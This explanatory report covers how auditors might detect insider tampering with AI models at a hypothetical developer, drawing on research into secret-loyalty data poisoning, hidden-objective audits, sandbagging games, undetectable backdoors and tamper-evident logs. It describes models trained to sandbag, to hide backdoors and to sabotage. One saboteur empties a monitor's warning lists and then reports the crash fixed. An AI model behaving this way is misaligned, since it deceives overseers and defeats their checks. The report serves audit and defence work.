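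To test this, Lamerton and Roger mixed the poisoned conversations with ordinary ones and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate a random sample of 100 from each mixture on a five-point scale of concern.

| Poisoned share of the data | Conversations with the top rating | Of those, how many were poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

The three samples of 100 should contain about 12, 6 and 3 poisoned conversations respectively, so the monitor gave its top rating to roughly a third to a half of them. It also gave that rating to two unpoisoned conversations in each sample, a false alarm rate of about 2%. The samples are too small for precise rates, but even one correctly flagged conversation would give an investigator a reason to look further.

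The same monitor would be nearly useless against 250 poisoned documents in a pre-training set. Suppose Larch trains on 260 billion tokens, as the largest models in the poisoning experiment did, and a typical document is about 1,700 tokens long. The set would then contain about 155 million documents, and a random sample of 100 would have roughly a 1 in 6,000 chance of including a poisoned one. If the monitor read every document, a 2% false alarm rate would produce about 3 million false alarms.

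Monitoring is more practical for post-training data, because there is much less of it. If Larch has 50,000 example conversations, a 2% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag 1,000 of them, which a few people could read in a week or two. But Lamerton and Roger warn that attackers may be able to write training data that passes on a behaviour without looking suspicious.

### Questioning the finished model

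An auditor without the training data must work from the model. With black-box access, she can send it questions and read its answers. With white-box access, she can also inspect its weights and its internal activity as it produces an answer.

Lamerton and Roger tested only black-box methods. Their main models came in three sizes, from 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. These models encouraged harmful acts in about 70% of the conversations designed to activate the loyalty, but at most once in 100 attempts when the conversation concerned a different politician. The researchers tried five ways of getting a model to reveal its loyalty, such as asking it directly or writing the first words of its answer for it. They used each method 30 times on each model and varied how much the auditor knew.

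| What the auditor knows | Highest detection rate, main models | Highest detection rate, diluted models |
|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% |
| Also the condition that activates the loyalty | 0% | 0% |
| Also the politician, but not the condition | 17% | 3% |

Dilution barely weakened the attack. The diluted models, which were trained on mixtures with 12.5%, 6.25% and 3.125% poison, still showed the loyalty in 55% to 65% of the relevant conversations.

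The researchers also used Petri, an automated auditing program that holds long conversations with a model. When Petri's instructions named both the politician and the condition, the main models showed their loyalty in 40% or 50% of 20 conversations. But the smallest model gave answers that looked loyal in 70% of conversations before any loyalty training. An auditor who saw only the trained model could easily have misread its answers.

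Auditors could test every plausible beneficiary, but this would take many conversations. With 100 possible beneficiaries, 100 possible conditions and 20 conversations for each combination, they would need 200,000. They could reduce this number by starting with the people best placed to tamper with the model, such as the chief executive at Larch.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of behaviours by planting 14 in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. One version subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another inserts weaknesses when it writes code for scoring other AI systems. The researchers planted each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it. They then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess, which made 56 models.

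The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model for a limited time and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The audit counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone and 58.0% of the time with its best tool, which used a second AI model to write many different pieces of text. The audited model then continued each piece as plain text instead of answering as an assistant.

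Success rates varied widely with how the models had been trained. For models that had learned their behaviour from documents, the best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time. For models that had learned it from example conversations and had the stronger training against confession, the average across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points. An insider who knows the auditors' methods would presumably choose the training that makes those methods least likely to succeed.

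Allowing ten guesses is also generous, because at Larch nine wrong guesses would mean nine investigations into behaviour that doesn't exist. AuditBench contains no clean models, so it can't be used to measure how often the agent would wrongly flag one. However, Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to make better use of their tools.

### Looking inside the model

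White-box access lets an auditor look for evidence that never appears in the model's answers. One tool, the sparse autoencoder, breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can label, such as "criticism of government". If features about regulation become active when someone asks an unrelated question, the auditor knows to ask about regulation next.

In one AuditBench case, a model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts through ordinary conversation and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. Two of the black-box tools did better, with 15 of 16.

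White-box tools were less helpful overall. On the models that were easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. The worst tool adjusted the model's internal activity to make it more honest. Models then confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time investigating these false leads.

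The agent caused some of this failure. For one model that cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder showed features related to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that finding a clue is easier than interpreting it.

Human experts have done better with deep access. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in the automated scoring used during its training, and to hide this aim. Four teams tried to discover what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the weights and the training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed.

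The result supports giving auditors deeper access, but it comes from four teams and one model. It also doesn't show how much the weights and the training data each contributed, since the successful teams had and used both. Larch's auditors should ask for the data as well as the weights.

### Models that hide what they can do

An executive who wanted to avoid restrictions on a dangerous model could train it to sandbag, or do worse on a test than it can. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could catch this in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. The work came mainly from the UK government's AI Security Institute.

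A red team of three or four people trained five models. Two sandbagged on certain tests unless the question contained a password. The other three were benign, but the red team could give them odd habits, such as switching languages or using double negatives, to mislead the auditors. An audit team of the same size then had to classify each model as sandbagging or benign.

In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours. They could question the models, read their answers and use probes, which are simple detectors for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly classifying all three benign models as sandbaggers.

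In the second phase, the auditors had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. They found the sandbagger they had missed, but still classified only two of the five models correctly, no more than if they had labelled all five as sandbaggers.

Black-box methods did badly because the red team had trained the sandbaggers to copy the answers of a real, weaker model, so their mistakes looked like those of a model that couldn't do the task. The probes did better and correctly pointed to one sandbagger, but the double negatives also triggered them. Black-box methods had mostly worked in an earlier practice game, where the red team made only a token effort, so the auditors' success depended heavily on how hard the red team tried to fool them.

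Training the models gave the most useful result. A single worked example of a test question restored the sandbagging models' full performance. Benign models sometimes improved too, so an improvement did not prove that anyone had tampered with the model. But an auditor who mainly wants to know how dangerous a model is can still train it briefly, test it again and rely on the higher score.

Taylor and colleagues caution that models with a password may be easier to restore than models that sandbag for other reasons. Their tests also had clear right answers. A model that deliberately gives slightly worse advice on open-ended questions would be harder to judge, because an auditor may have no perfect answer to train it on.

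Auditors have done much better against models that don't try to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (January 2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested the audit that Anthropic uses before releasing a model. They trained three models to sabotage the company's own work and added two benign ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a human researcher with two hours to study the results identified all five models correctly.

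One saboteur was asked to repair a monitoring program that kept crashing. It emptied the lists of warning signs the program was supposed to search for, then reported that the problem was fixed. This would have stopped the crashes, so a colleague who checked only that the program ran would have accepted the repair.

The human was essential because the agent's summary exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had almost always flagged the incriminating conversations individually, but averaging thousands of results hid them. Larch could make the same mistake if its board saw only average safety scores, so someone should read the worst conversations in full.

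### Comparing a model with a clean version

A suspicious result is weak evidence of tampering unless the auditor knows how an untampered model would behave. The 1.5-billion-parameter model, for example, sounded loyal before its loyalty training. An auditor with a known clean version can ask the narrower question of what has changed.

Reese and colleagues found such comparisons useful in the US intelligence programme on hidden backdoors. Searching a model's weights for unusual patterns worked mainly on small models, and worked best when the researchers had a reference set of similar models. Methods that worked on one kind of AI, such as image recognition, often failed on another, such as language, so a reference set for one doesn't help much with the other.

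A clean copy of the same model is a better baseline than a collection of similar models. Sheshadri and colleagues describe work by Minder and colleagues, who had an AI agent compare a model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. The agent could infer the subject of the fine-tuning much more accurately than agents that only asked questions. Larch could make the same comparison with saved checkpoints. If the auditors find that political behaviour changed between the March and April checkpoints, they can look at who altered the data in those weeks.

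The reference model needs to have had similar training, though. In Anthropic's test, the three saboteurs had clearly worse safety scores than the public version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, but so did the two benign models, because they had also gone through extra training. Comparing all five with the public version would have flagged the saboteurs but also, wrongly, the benign models.

The reference model also has to be benign. If an insider poisoned Larch's web data, every checkpoint from the end of pre-training onwards may contain the backdoor, in which case comparing them would not reveal it. The rules of the sandbagging game guaranteed that the auditors' reference model was benign, but Larch's auditors would need some other reason to trust theirs.

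Reese and colleagues report that nobody can yet remove a backdoor and be certain that nothing remains. If Larch finds one, retraining from a checkpoint saved before the tampering would therefore be safer than trying to repair the model.

### Is black-box access enough?

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argued that auditors need more than a model's answers. White-box access lets them attack the model more effectively, interpret its internal activity and fine-tune it. Access to documents, code and training data lets them see how the company built the model and choose better tests.

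*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit should have at least black-box access. Black-box audits work on any kind of model and expose fewer of the company's secrets. They also produce evidence of what the system does, rather than relying on someone's description of it. Setting this minimum still leaves room to ask for more access where the risk justifies it.

Later experiments mostly support Casper and colleagues when someone is trying to hide something. In the game run by Marks and colleagues, the team that could only ask questions failed. Black-box methods also failed against the sandbaggers and the narrow loyalties. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that someone can plant a backdoor that no practical amount of questioning will find.

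AuditBench is the main evidence on the other side, because the agent's best tools were all black-box. But black-box access can include more than an ordinary chatbot customer usually gets. The most successful tool had the model continue raw text outside the usual conversation format, and another wrote the start of the model's answer. A company can let auditors do both without showing them the weights. Larch could honestly say that it gives auditors black-box access and still withhold the methods that work best.

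The experiments also support white-box access less strongly than the debate might suggest. Reading a model's internal activity helped auditors in some cases and misled them in others. Fine-tuning, which also requires more than ordinary black-box access, had a clearer benefit in the sandbagging game. Lamerton and Roger found training data more revealing than any of their questions. They did not try white-box methods, so their results don't show whether those would have found the loyalty.

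*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* treats the evasion of black-box audits as a reason for more technical research. In the meantime, an auditor who has only questioned the model can report a problem she finds, but has little basis for saying that the model has none.

### When the adversary chooses the evidence

In all these experiments on finished models, the auditors received the models that contained the hidden behaviour. If Larch's head of research hands over a clean checkpoint instead, even the best tool in AuditBench will fail, because the checkpoint doesn't contain the behaviour. The success rates therefore don't apply to an auditor who gets her evidence from the person she is investigating.

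The failures in these experiments still apply when the company itself is dishonest. Auditors who missed a sandbagging model with access to the real model would not do better with less evidence. The poisoning results also hold, because the company can add 250 documents to its own training data without having to evade anyone's checks.

Access to training data is much less useful to auditors if someone can alter the data first. Larch could remove the poisoned conversations before giving the data to its auditors, and their monitor would correctly report finding nothing suspicious. Records of staff activity are similarly less useful if an administrator can edit them first, as is code review if the reviewers see a different version from the one that runs.

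The sandbagging game came closest to this situation because the red team chose both the models and the tests to win, but a referee enforced rules that no real company would have to follow. For example, a sandbagger had to perform at least ten percentage points better with its password, and the auditors had a reference model they could trust. The auditors' remedy of training a model on a worked example could still help against a dishonest company, since auditors can write the example themselves, but they have to train the model that Larch really uses.

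A company can also mislead auditors by controlling what they know about its work. Anthropic's saboteurs misbehaved mainly on tasks that resembled the company's internal work, and Treutlein and colleagues expected them to be hard to distinguish from benign models without such prompts. An outside auditor who doesn't know how Larch's engineers use the model may never test it in a situation where it misbehaves.

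*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* says that the results of black-box audits accurately reflect how a system behaves in practice. That is true only if the auditor uses customer accounts that Larch can't link to her. Even then, questioning revealed none of the narrow loyalties when the auditor didn't know the beneficiary.

Outside auditors therefore have weak tests of the model customers use and stronger tests of the files Larch provides. To rely on the stronger tests, they need a way to confirm that those files are the ones Larch trained on and serves.

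## What a cryptographic commitment proves and what it leaves open

To tell whether the files Larch hands over are the ones it trained and released, an auditor needs something that Larch fixed earlier and can't change now. A commitment can provide this. On the day of release, Larch publishes a short value, c, and keeps the files private. If Larch gives the auditor the files a year later, she can check them against c.

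A commitment is binding, which means that Larch cannot later pass off a different file as the one it used to compute c. It is also hiding, which means that nobody can work out the file from c before Larch reveals it.

### Building a commitment from a hash

The usual construction is

c = H(m, r),

where H is a hash function such as SHA-256, m is the data and r is a random number that Larch keeps secret. To open the commitment, Larch reveals m and r, and anyone can recompute the hash and compare it with c.

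The hash function makes the commitment binding, because Larch could open c to a different system prompt only with a second pair of m and r that has the same fingerprint. The random number should have a fixed length. Otherwise, Larch could move a few characters from the end of m to the start of r and claim to have committed to a shorter prompt.

Hiding depends on r. Suppose Larch published only H(m) for its new prompt, and a journalist suspected that the new prompt was last month's plus one sentence favouring a political party. With 200 parties and 50 ways to word the sentence, she would have 10,000 candidates, which a laptop can hash in under a second. If one of them matched, she would know the prompt. If the commitment also included an r of 256 random bits, she would have to try each candidate with about 10^77 values of r. Nobody could guess a file of weights, but r is still useful for weights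 because without it a buyer of stolen ones could use c to confirm that they were genuine.

Both properties rely on limits on computing power. If only one prompt fits c, an infinitely fast computer could find it by trying every possibility. If several fit, Larch could use the same computer to find a second one and cheat.

Larch could also make two commitments on the same day, one to a neutral prompt and one to a slanted prompt, and later open whichever suited it. Each commitment therefore needs a label and an entry in a public list, so that anyone can see how many Larch made for each release.

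### Hash trees

Larch can commit to a long list of records by publishing one value if it arranges their fingerprints in a tree. For four records, A, B, C and D, Larch hashes each one, then hashes the fingerprints of A and B together and those of C and D together. Finally, it hashes these two results together and publishes the resulting value, called the root, which changes if any record changes.

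To prove that C is in the list, Larch sends the auditor C, the fingerprint of D and the combined fingerprint of A and B. She hashes C, combines the result with D's fingerprint, combines that with the fingerprint for A and B, and checks that the result matches the published root. The proof needs two fingerprints for four records, and one more each time the list doubles. A list of 1,048,576 (2^20) records therefore needs 20 fingerprints of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes.

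This proof also gives the auditor D's fingerprint. If D is a short prompt, she could try to guess it as the journalist did, so Larch should put a commitment with its own r at each position in the tree.

An older design, the hash chain, includes the previous entry's fingerprint in each new entry. It also detects changes, but checking one entry can mean working through much of the chain. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) compared a hash chain with its own tree design on a log of 80 million events. Proving that one event was in the log might take 800 megabytes with the chain, but took 3 kilobytes with the tree. Certificate Transparency, a public record of website certificates, uses the same kind of tree (Nordberg, 2014, *Auditable logs?*).

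### Proving that a log only grew

A log's root changes whenever someone adds an entry. An auditor who has Monday's root and Friday's root can see that they differ, but she needs to know whether Larch only added entries or also altered old ones.

Suppose the log had three entries on Monday and has seven on Friday. In Crosby and Wallach's design, Larch sends the auditor five fingerprints: one for entries 1 and 2 together, one each for entries 3 and 4, one for entries 5 and 6 together, and one for entry 7. The auditor rebuilds Monday's root from the first two, with the unused places marked as empty, and Friday's root from all five. If both match the roots Larch published, the first three entries are the same in both versions, because the same fingerprints went into both calculations. If an administrator had changed entry 2 on Wednesday, he could not find five fingerprints that produced both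 roots.

The auditor never has to see the entries, and the proof stays short even for a large log. The system is also fast enough for a company like Larch. Crosby and Wallach recorded 1,750 events a second on one processor core, and a million log entries a day averages about 12 a second.

The log's design assumes that its operator is completely untrustworthy and that at least one auditor is honest. The person who adds an entry has to follow the rules only while adding it. When a Larch release engineer records an approval, she receives a new signed root and must pass it to the auditors at once. If she later conspires with an administrator to erase the approval, the auditors will already have a root that covers it. This protects the record as long as the two start to collude after the auditors have received the root.

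An administrator could still destroy the log. Crosby and Wallach consider it impractical to prevent this while he has custody of the records, so Larch would need copies elsewhere.

### Protecting entries made before a break-in

An outsider who breaks into a logging machine usually wants to erase the traces of how he got in. *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) describes a log in which he cannot read entries made before the break-in or alter them without detection.

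The logging machine and a trusted machine start with the same secret key. The logging machine uses this key to compute a checksum for entry 1, which nobody can compute without the key. It then hashes the key to get a new one for entry 2 and permanently deletes the old one. An intruder who breaks in after entry 500 finds the key for entry 501 but cannot reverse the hash to recover the key for entry 500, and so cannot write a replacement for that entry that passes the check. The intruder can delete entries, but the trusted machine can derive all the keys from the first one and will detect the gap when it next receives the log.

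Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that after a break-in, the machine will log whatever the attacker wants. They also note that cryptography can reveal a deletion, but preventing one takes hardware such as a write-once disk or a paper printout. They add that if the machine has a fast, reliable connection to a trusted one, it can simply send every entry there immediately. Larch's servers are nearly always online, so this simpler arrangement would be enough for most of its records.

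The design also protects better against intruders than against administrators. One of Larch's eight administrators could save the first key while setting up the log and later use it to rewrite every entry. Whoever runs the trusted machine has the same power, so it should be run by someone the administrators don't control.

### Equivocation and witnesses

An administrator who cannot alter a log unnoticed could still keep two versions of it. The administrator could give Larch's board a log containing the entry "weights replaced on 20 March" and give a regulator one that omits it. Entries are only added to each log, never changed or removed, so each log passes every check its recipient runs on it. This is called equivocation, and it is detected only if the board and the regulator compare the roots of their logs.

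If they hold different roots for logs of the same length, Larch's signatures on both roots let anyone verify that it cheated. If the logs have different lengths, they can ask Larch to prove that the longer log extends the shorter one, which it won't be able to do.

Larch's customers can leave this comparison to witnesses, outside organisations that collect the roots, check the growth proofs and sign each root that passes. Suppose there are five witnesses and a bank accepts a root only if three have signed it. Two conflicting roots would need six signatures between them, so at least one witness would have to sign both. An honest witness that keeps proper records would refuse. The bank also has to get the witnesses' public keys from a source other than Larch, or Larch could invent five witnesses and sign for them.

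Separate logs can also be used to check one another. Schneier and Kelsey suggested that machines regularly record the current state of each other's logs, so that if an attacker rewrote one log, it would conflict with the records on the other machines. *Secure History Preservation through Timeline Entanglement* (Maniatis and Baker, 2002) extended the idea to organisations that don't trust each other. If Larch and two rival developers exchanged roots every hour, each would hold copies of the others' roots as evidence, and the others could not secretly change those copies.

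### A swap after release

Suppose Larch plans to release a model on 1 March. Its evaluators write a report that includes the hash of the weights they tested. Larch commits separately to the weights, the system prompt and the report, and combines the three commitments in a tree. Three of the four key-holders sign the root, and Larch adds it to a log with outside witnesses. Larch publishes the prompt and the random number used to commit to it, so anyone can check that commitment, but keeps the weights and the report confidential.

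On 20 March, one of the 40 people who can overwrite the weights replaces the file on the serving machines' storage with a backdoored version. Whether anyone notices depends on what they compare.

| Who checks | What they compare | What they find |
|---|---|---|
| The serving machines | The file they are about to load with the signed commitment | A mismatch, unless someone has switched off the check |
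| The head of evaluation | The file in serving storage with the hash in her report | A mismatch, but a match if she checks her own saved copy instead |
| An outside auditor | The file Larch gives her with the published commitment | A mismatch if she gets the new file, a match if she gets the original |
| The witnesses | The log's latest root with earlier ones | Nothing wrong, because the swap added no entry |
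| The bank | The published prompt with its commitment | A match, because the prompt did not change |

The serving machines' check is the most useful because it can stop the new file before any user receives an answer from it. The witnesses and the bank do their checks correctly but learn nothing about the weights.

The insider could try to make the records match the new file. If she alters the old commitment, the witnesses will see that the log no longer extends the earlier version. If she adds a commitment to the new weights, she needs three key-holders to sign it, and it will appear in the log as a second release. The evaluators' report contains the hash of the old weights, so she would need a new report too. Her best option is to persuade an administrator to turn off the serving machines' check. Then the swap stays hidden until someone hashes the file in use.

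### Gaps that a valid commitment leaves

A commitment, like a signature, can cover data that someone has already poisoned. If Larch commits to its training data in February and an investigator later finds poisoned documents in it, the commitment proves that they were there by February, which rules out anyone who joined the company in March.

Proofs about the log also can't reveal events that nobody logged. A research engineer could fine-tune a copy of the model without recording it, and every proof would still succeed. Larch can make some actions depend on a log entry, for example by having its serving machines reject any weights that don't appear in the log. Training is harder to control this way, because a processor will run a program whether or not anyone has logged it.

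The 20 March swap shows a third gap, between the file Larch committed to and the one it runs. Someone inside Larch can hash the live file, but the bank can't. Attestation and zero-knowledge proofs can give outsiders evidence about which model is running.

A signed statement can also be false. Suppose an evaluator writes that the model refused 98% of harmful requests when the true figure was 71%, and three key-holders sign without rerunning the test. Their signatures are still valid. *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006) reproduces Kelsey's warning that cryptographic logs work only if the machine is behaving correctly when it writes the entries. Larch does gain a record of the number that the evaluator can't revise later. If auditors rerun the test on the committed weights and get 71%, they can prove what Larch claimed and who signed it.

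Finally, these checks detect tampering only if someone performs them. Crosby and Wallach argue that a log isn't tamper-evident if its operator knows which entries won't be audited, because he can alter those without being caught. An administrator who shows a false log to a single bank can be caught only if that bank compares its root with someone else's. Larch's software should therefore make this comparison automatically for each customer, who should get the software from someone other than Larch.

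### Backdoors that nobody can detect

If tampering happened before the commitment, auditors could still try to find it by examining the committed model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) proves that for some models, no feasible examination can detect a backdoor.

They studied classifiers, models that give a yes-or-no answer, such as whether to approve a loan. In their definition of a backdoor, the attacker trains a classifier and keeps a secret key. With the key, she can slightly change any input so that the classifier gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient program can distinguish the classifier from one that an honest person trained. "Efficient" excludes programs that would take impossibly long, such as those that try every key. They proved one result for auditors who can only give the model inputs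 and see its answers, and another for auditors who can see everything in it.

| | Black-box result | White-box result |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any classifier | Two kinds of network with one hidden layer |
| What the auditor can do | Ask the model questions | Also read all the weights and training data |
| What the attacker changes | The finished model | Only the random numbers used in training |
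| Assumption | One-way functions exist | Certain problems about lattices, or about finding hidden patterns in random data, are hard |

One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on them. The black-box backdoor uses a digital signature, the same tool Larch uses to protect its releases. The attacker adds to the model a small component that treats part of each input as a possible signature. On a loan application, that part could be the last digits of the requested amount and other details that nobody looks at. If the signature is valid, the component reverses the model's answer. Without the secret key, a tester can't trigger the reversal with any practical number of test applications, even after seeing earlier applications that triggered it.

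An auditor who can read the model might notice the component that checks signatures, because the construction does not hide it. She still could not trigger it, but she would have good reason to reject the model.

The white-box backdoor has no such component. In a network of random Fourier features, the first layer multiplies the input by rows of random numbers and takes cosines of the results, and training adjusts only the next layer. The attacker chooses rows that look random, but multiplying any of them by her key gives a number very close to a whole number plus a half, such as 3.5 or −1.5. Adding the key to an input therefore shifts each cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses the sign of every cosine and so of the classifier's answer. To detect the pattern without the key, an auditor would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe is as hard as certain problems about lattices,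 which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

This backdoor is easier to copy. Anyone who sees one application before and after the change can subtract one version from the other to get the key, then use it on any application.

The attacker followed the training procedure exactly and used the right data. If Larch committed to both and proved that it had run the training correctly, the backdoor could still be there, because it came from the random numbers used in training. Any scheme for verifying training therefore has to cover the random numbers too. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest having several parties generate them together, and commitments provide a way to do that. Suppose Larch picks 412 and an auditor picks 873. Each publishes a commitment to its number. Then both reveal their numbers, add them and keep the last three digits, which gives 285. Hiding prevents either from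 choosing after seeing the other's number, and binding prevents either from changing its own number afterwards. If either chose at random, the result is random. Larch could still refuse to reveal its number if it disliked the result, so a refusal should count as a failed check.

### How far the theorem reaches

The white-box result does not cover Larch's assistant, which has many layers, all with learned weights. Later researchers have extended the result, but none of the results described here fully covers an ordinary large language model.

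Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, planted backdoors in some many-layered networks that even unlimited computing power would barely help an auditor detect. The method requires a first layer of fixed random numbers that compresses the input, inputs that are whole numbers within a range, and later layers that neither stretch nor shrink differences too much. The attacker also gets a different power, the ability to make two distinct inputs produce unusually similar outputs. Bogdanov and colleagues criticise the 2022 random Fourier backdoor as weak because people without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the model even more effectively.

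*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) extends white-box undetectability to standard pre-trained image classifiers. One known method of backdooring language models relies on a very powerful form of program obfuscation that remains impractical. Another builds cryptographic functions directly into the model's weights. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), an auditor with the weights can't trigger the second kind of backdoor, but it isn't fully undetectable.

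Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built the original white-box backdoor with two ordinary Python libraries. Their statistical tests found no difference between clean and backdoored models. These tests are much weaker evidence than the proof, since a better test might have found a difference, but they show that the construction works in practice.

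What an insider can hide also depends on what she can change. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples, meaning the answers it learns to give. The attack works only if the model can learn the secret rule for when to misbehave from those examples, and in that case a defender with as many labelled examples can train her own model to learn the same rule.

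Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the rule depended on one secret position in a list of 16 numbers, the attacked models followed it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule mixed all 16 numbers with a secret key, neither the attacked models nor the defender's models did better than chance.

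At Larch, this limits a contractor who can edit only the answers in the training data, but a research engineer who can choose the random numbers or write weights directly has more options. Kaneko's argument also assumes that the defender has a supply of examples that trigger the backdoor, which Larch's auditors would not normally have.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Someone might be able to remove a backdoor without detecting it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them.

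The method develops an older technique for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers and keeps only the last two digits, but gives wrong answers to a random 15% of questions. To add 31 and 46, a user picks a random number, say 70, and asks the program for 31 + 70, which gives 01, and 46 − 70, which gives 76. The user then asks for 01 + 76, which gives 77, the correct answer. All three answers will be right about 61% of the time, so repeating the process with new random numbers and taking the most common result will almost always give 77. An attacker who corrupted the program's answer to 31 + 46 would gain nothing, because the user doesn't ask that question directly.

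Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that similar methods work on models if the correct answers follow certain mathematical patterns. For example, the answers might be close to a linear function of the input, like a price that rises by a fixed amount per square metre. The defender only needs to query the model, which must be accurate on average. She can test its accuracy with a small sample, but she has to assume that the correct answers follow such a pattern.

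The assistant's answers have no known pattern of this kind. If a bank asks whether a contract is risky, the auditors can't split the question into random-looking ones and add up the answers. The researchers call their results preliminary evidence that such methods might one day work on real models.

Goldwasser and colleagues had already considered two simpler remedies in 2022. One adds random noise to each input and averages the model's answers. This defeats a backdoor that relies on very small changes to the input, but an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can use larger changes. The other remedy is to train the model a little more, but they proved that an attacker can rebuild any neural network with one extra layer so that further training by the standard method has no effect on it. An auditor might become suspicious if training never changed the model, but would still have to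 replace it.

### Thompson's compiler

Tampering can also enter through tools such as the compiler, which translates source code into instructions for a machine. In his 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust", Ken Thompson described a tampered compiler that added a secret password to the login program when compiling it. When it compiled a new version of the compiler, it inserted the code that made both changes. Thompson could then delete that code from the compiler's source. Anyone who read the source of either program would find nothing wrong, but recompiling the compiler with the tampered version would put the code back.

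Hashes and signatures don't show that a program was built from a given piece of source code. If Larch commits to both the clean source code and the tampered program, each will match its commitment.

*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) proposed using a second, unrelated compiler to check whether a suspect compiler matches its source code. The second compiler first compiles the suspect compiler's source code. The resulting program should do the same job as the suspect compiler, but its exact instructions will differ because a different compiler produced it. This program then compiles the same source code again. If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with, the final program should match it bit for bit. A mismatch could mean tampering or a harmless difference in how someone built the program, so an engineer would have to investigate.

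The test assumes that the second compiler doesn't contain the same trick and that compiling the same code twice gives identical results. The second compiler is like a second approver from another department, because an attacker would have to corrupt two unrelated compilers in compatible ways. A match shows that the program corresponds to its source code. A backdoor in the source code would not prevent a match, so someone still has to read the code.

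Larch could use this method for the software around its model. The 2025 survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* describes attacks in which the tools that prepare a model for use insert a backdoor into a clean design. It recommends combining Wheeler's method with builds that anyone can repeat exactly, to confirm that the program that runs comes from the design that engineers checked.

Applying it to the weights is much harder. The nearest equivalent would be to train the model a second time on independent machines and compare the results. Processors vary in how they round numbers, and these small differences grow over a long training run, so two runs would normally give different weights even without tampering. Larch would also have to pay for the second run.

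Even an exact match would prove less for a model than for a compiler. The comparison could expose an engineer who swapped the weights after training, but a model's equivalent of source code includes its training data, which nobody can check by reading. As in Thompson's trick, a tampered assistant that writes training examples for the next version may pass on its hidden behaviour, even after Larch has deleted the original poisoned data. Two training runs on those examples would match, and both models could contain the backdoor.

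## Experiments on proving how a model was trained

Larch can check a finished model against its hash, but during training the weights change at every step, and nobody knows in advance what the next hash should be. To check a step, an auditor has to repeat it, using the weights from before the step and the batch of documents Larch says it used, and compare the result with the weights Larch recorded.

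### Why repeated runs differ

The auditor will rarely get exactly the same weights. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. On most machines, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. The processors used for training do many additions in parallel, and the order can vary from one run to the next.

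In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) measured how these differences build up. They trained two image classifiers for 78,000 steps each, then repeated the training with the same starting weights and the same data in the same order. They divided the gap between original and repeat by the distance between two independently trained models. For the smaller classifier, the result was about 0.001 when they repeated one step at a time and 0.955 when they repeated the whole run, which means the full repeat was almost as far from the original as an independently trained model would be.

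Software settings that make some operations reproducible cut the gap for the whole run to 0.569. They also slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point, and they didn't help with the larger classifier.

An auditor learns very little from comparing the final weights of two long training runs. She can learn more by repeating short segments from saved checkpoints and accepting small differences in the results. Her tolerance needs to be loose enough to accept honest work but tight enough to reject altered work.

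### Proof-of-learning

Jia and colleagues built a scheme called proof-of-learning on this idea to settle disputes over who trained a stolen model, and to check the work of outsiders who do part of a company's training. The trainer saves a checkpoint at regular intervals, along with the settings, a list of the data used at each step and fingerprints of that data. She signs the record and can have it timestamped, which commits her to it.

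The verifier first tests whether the starting weights look random, which stops a thief from presenting a stolen model as a random starting point. The smaller classifier's weights failed this test after about seven training steps. If a run starts from an existing model, as fine-tuning does, the trainer also needs a proof for that model.

The verifier then reruns only the training between checkpoints where the weights changed most. Honest training usually changes the weights gradually, whereas a thief who fakes a short series of checkpoints from random weights to the stolen ones would need some large changes.

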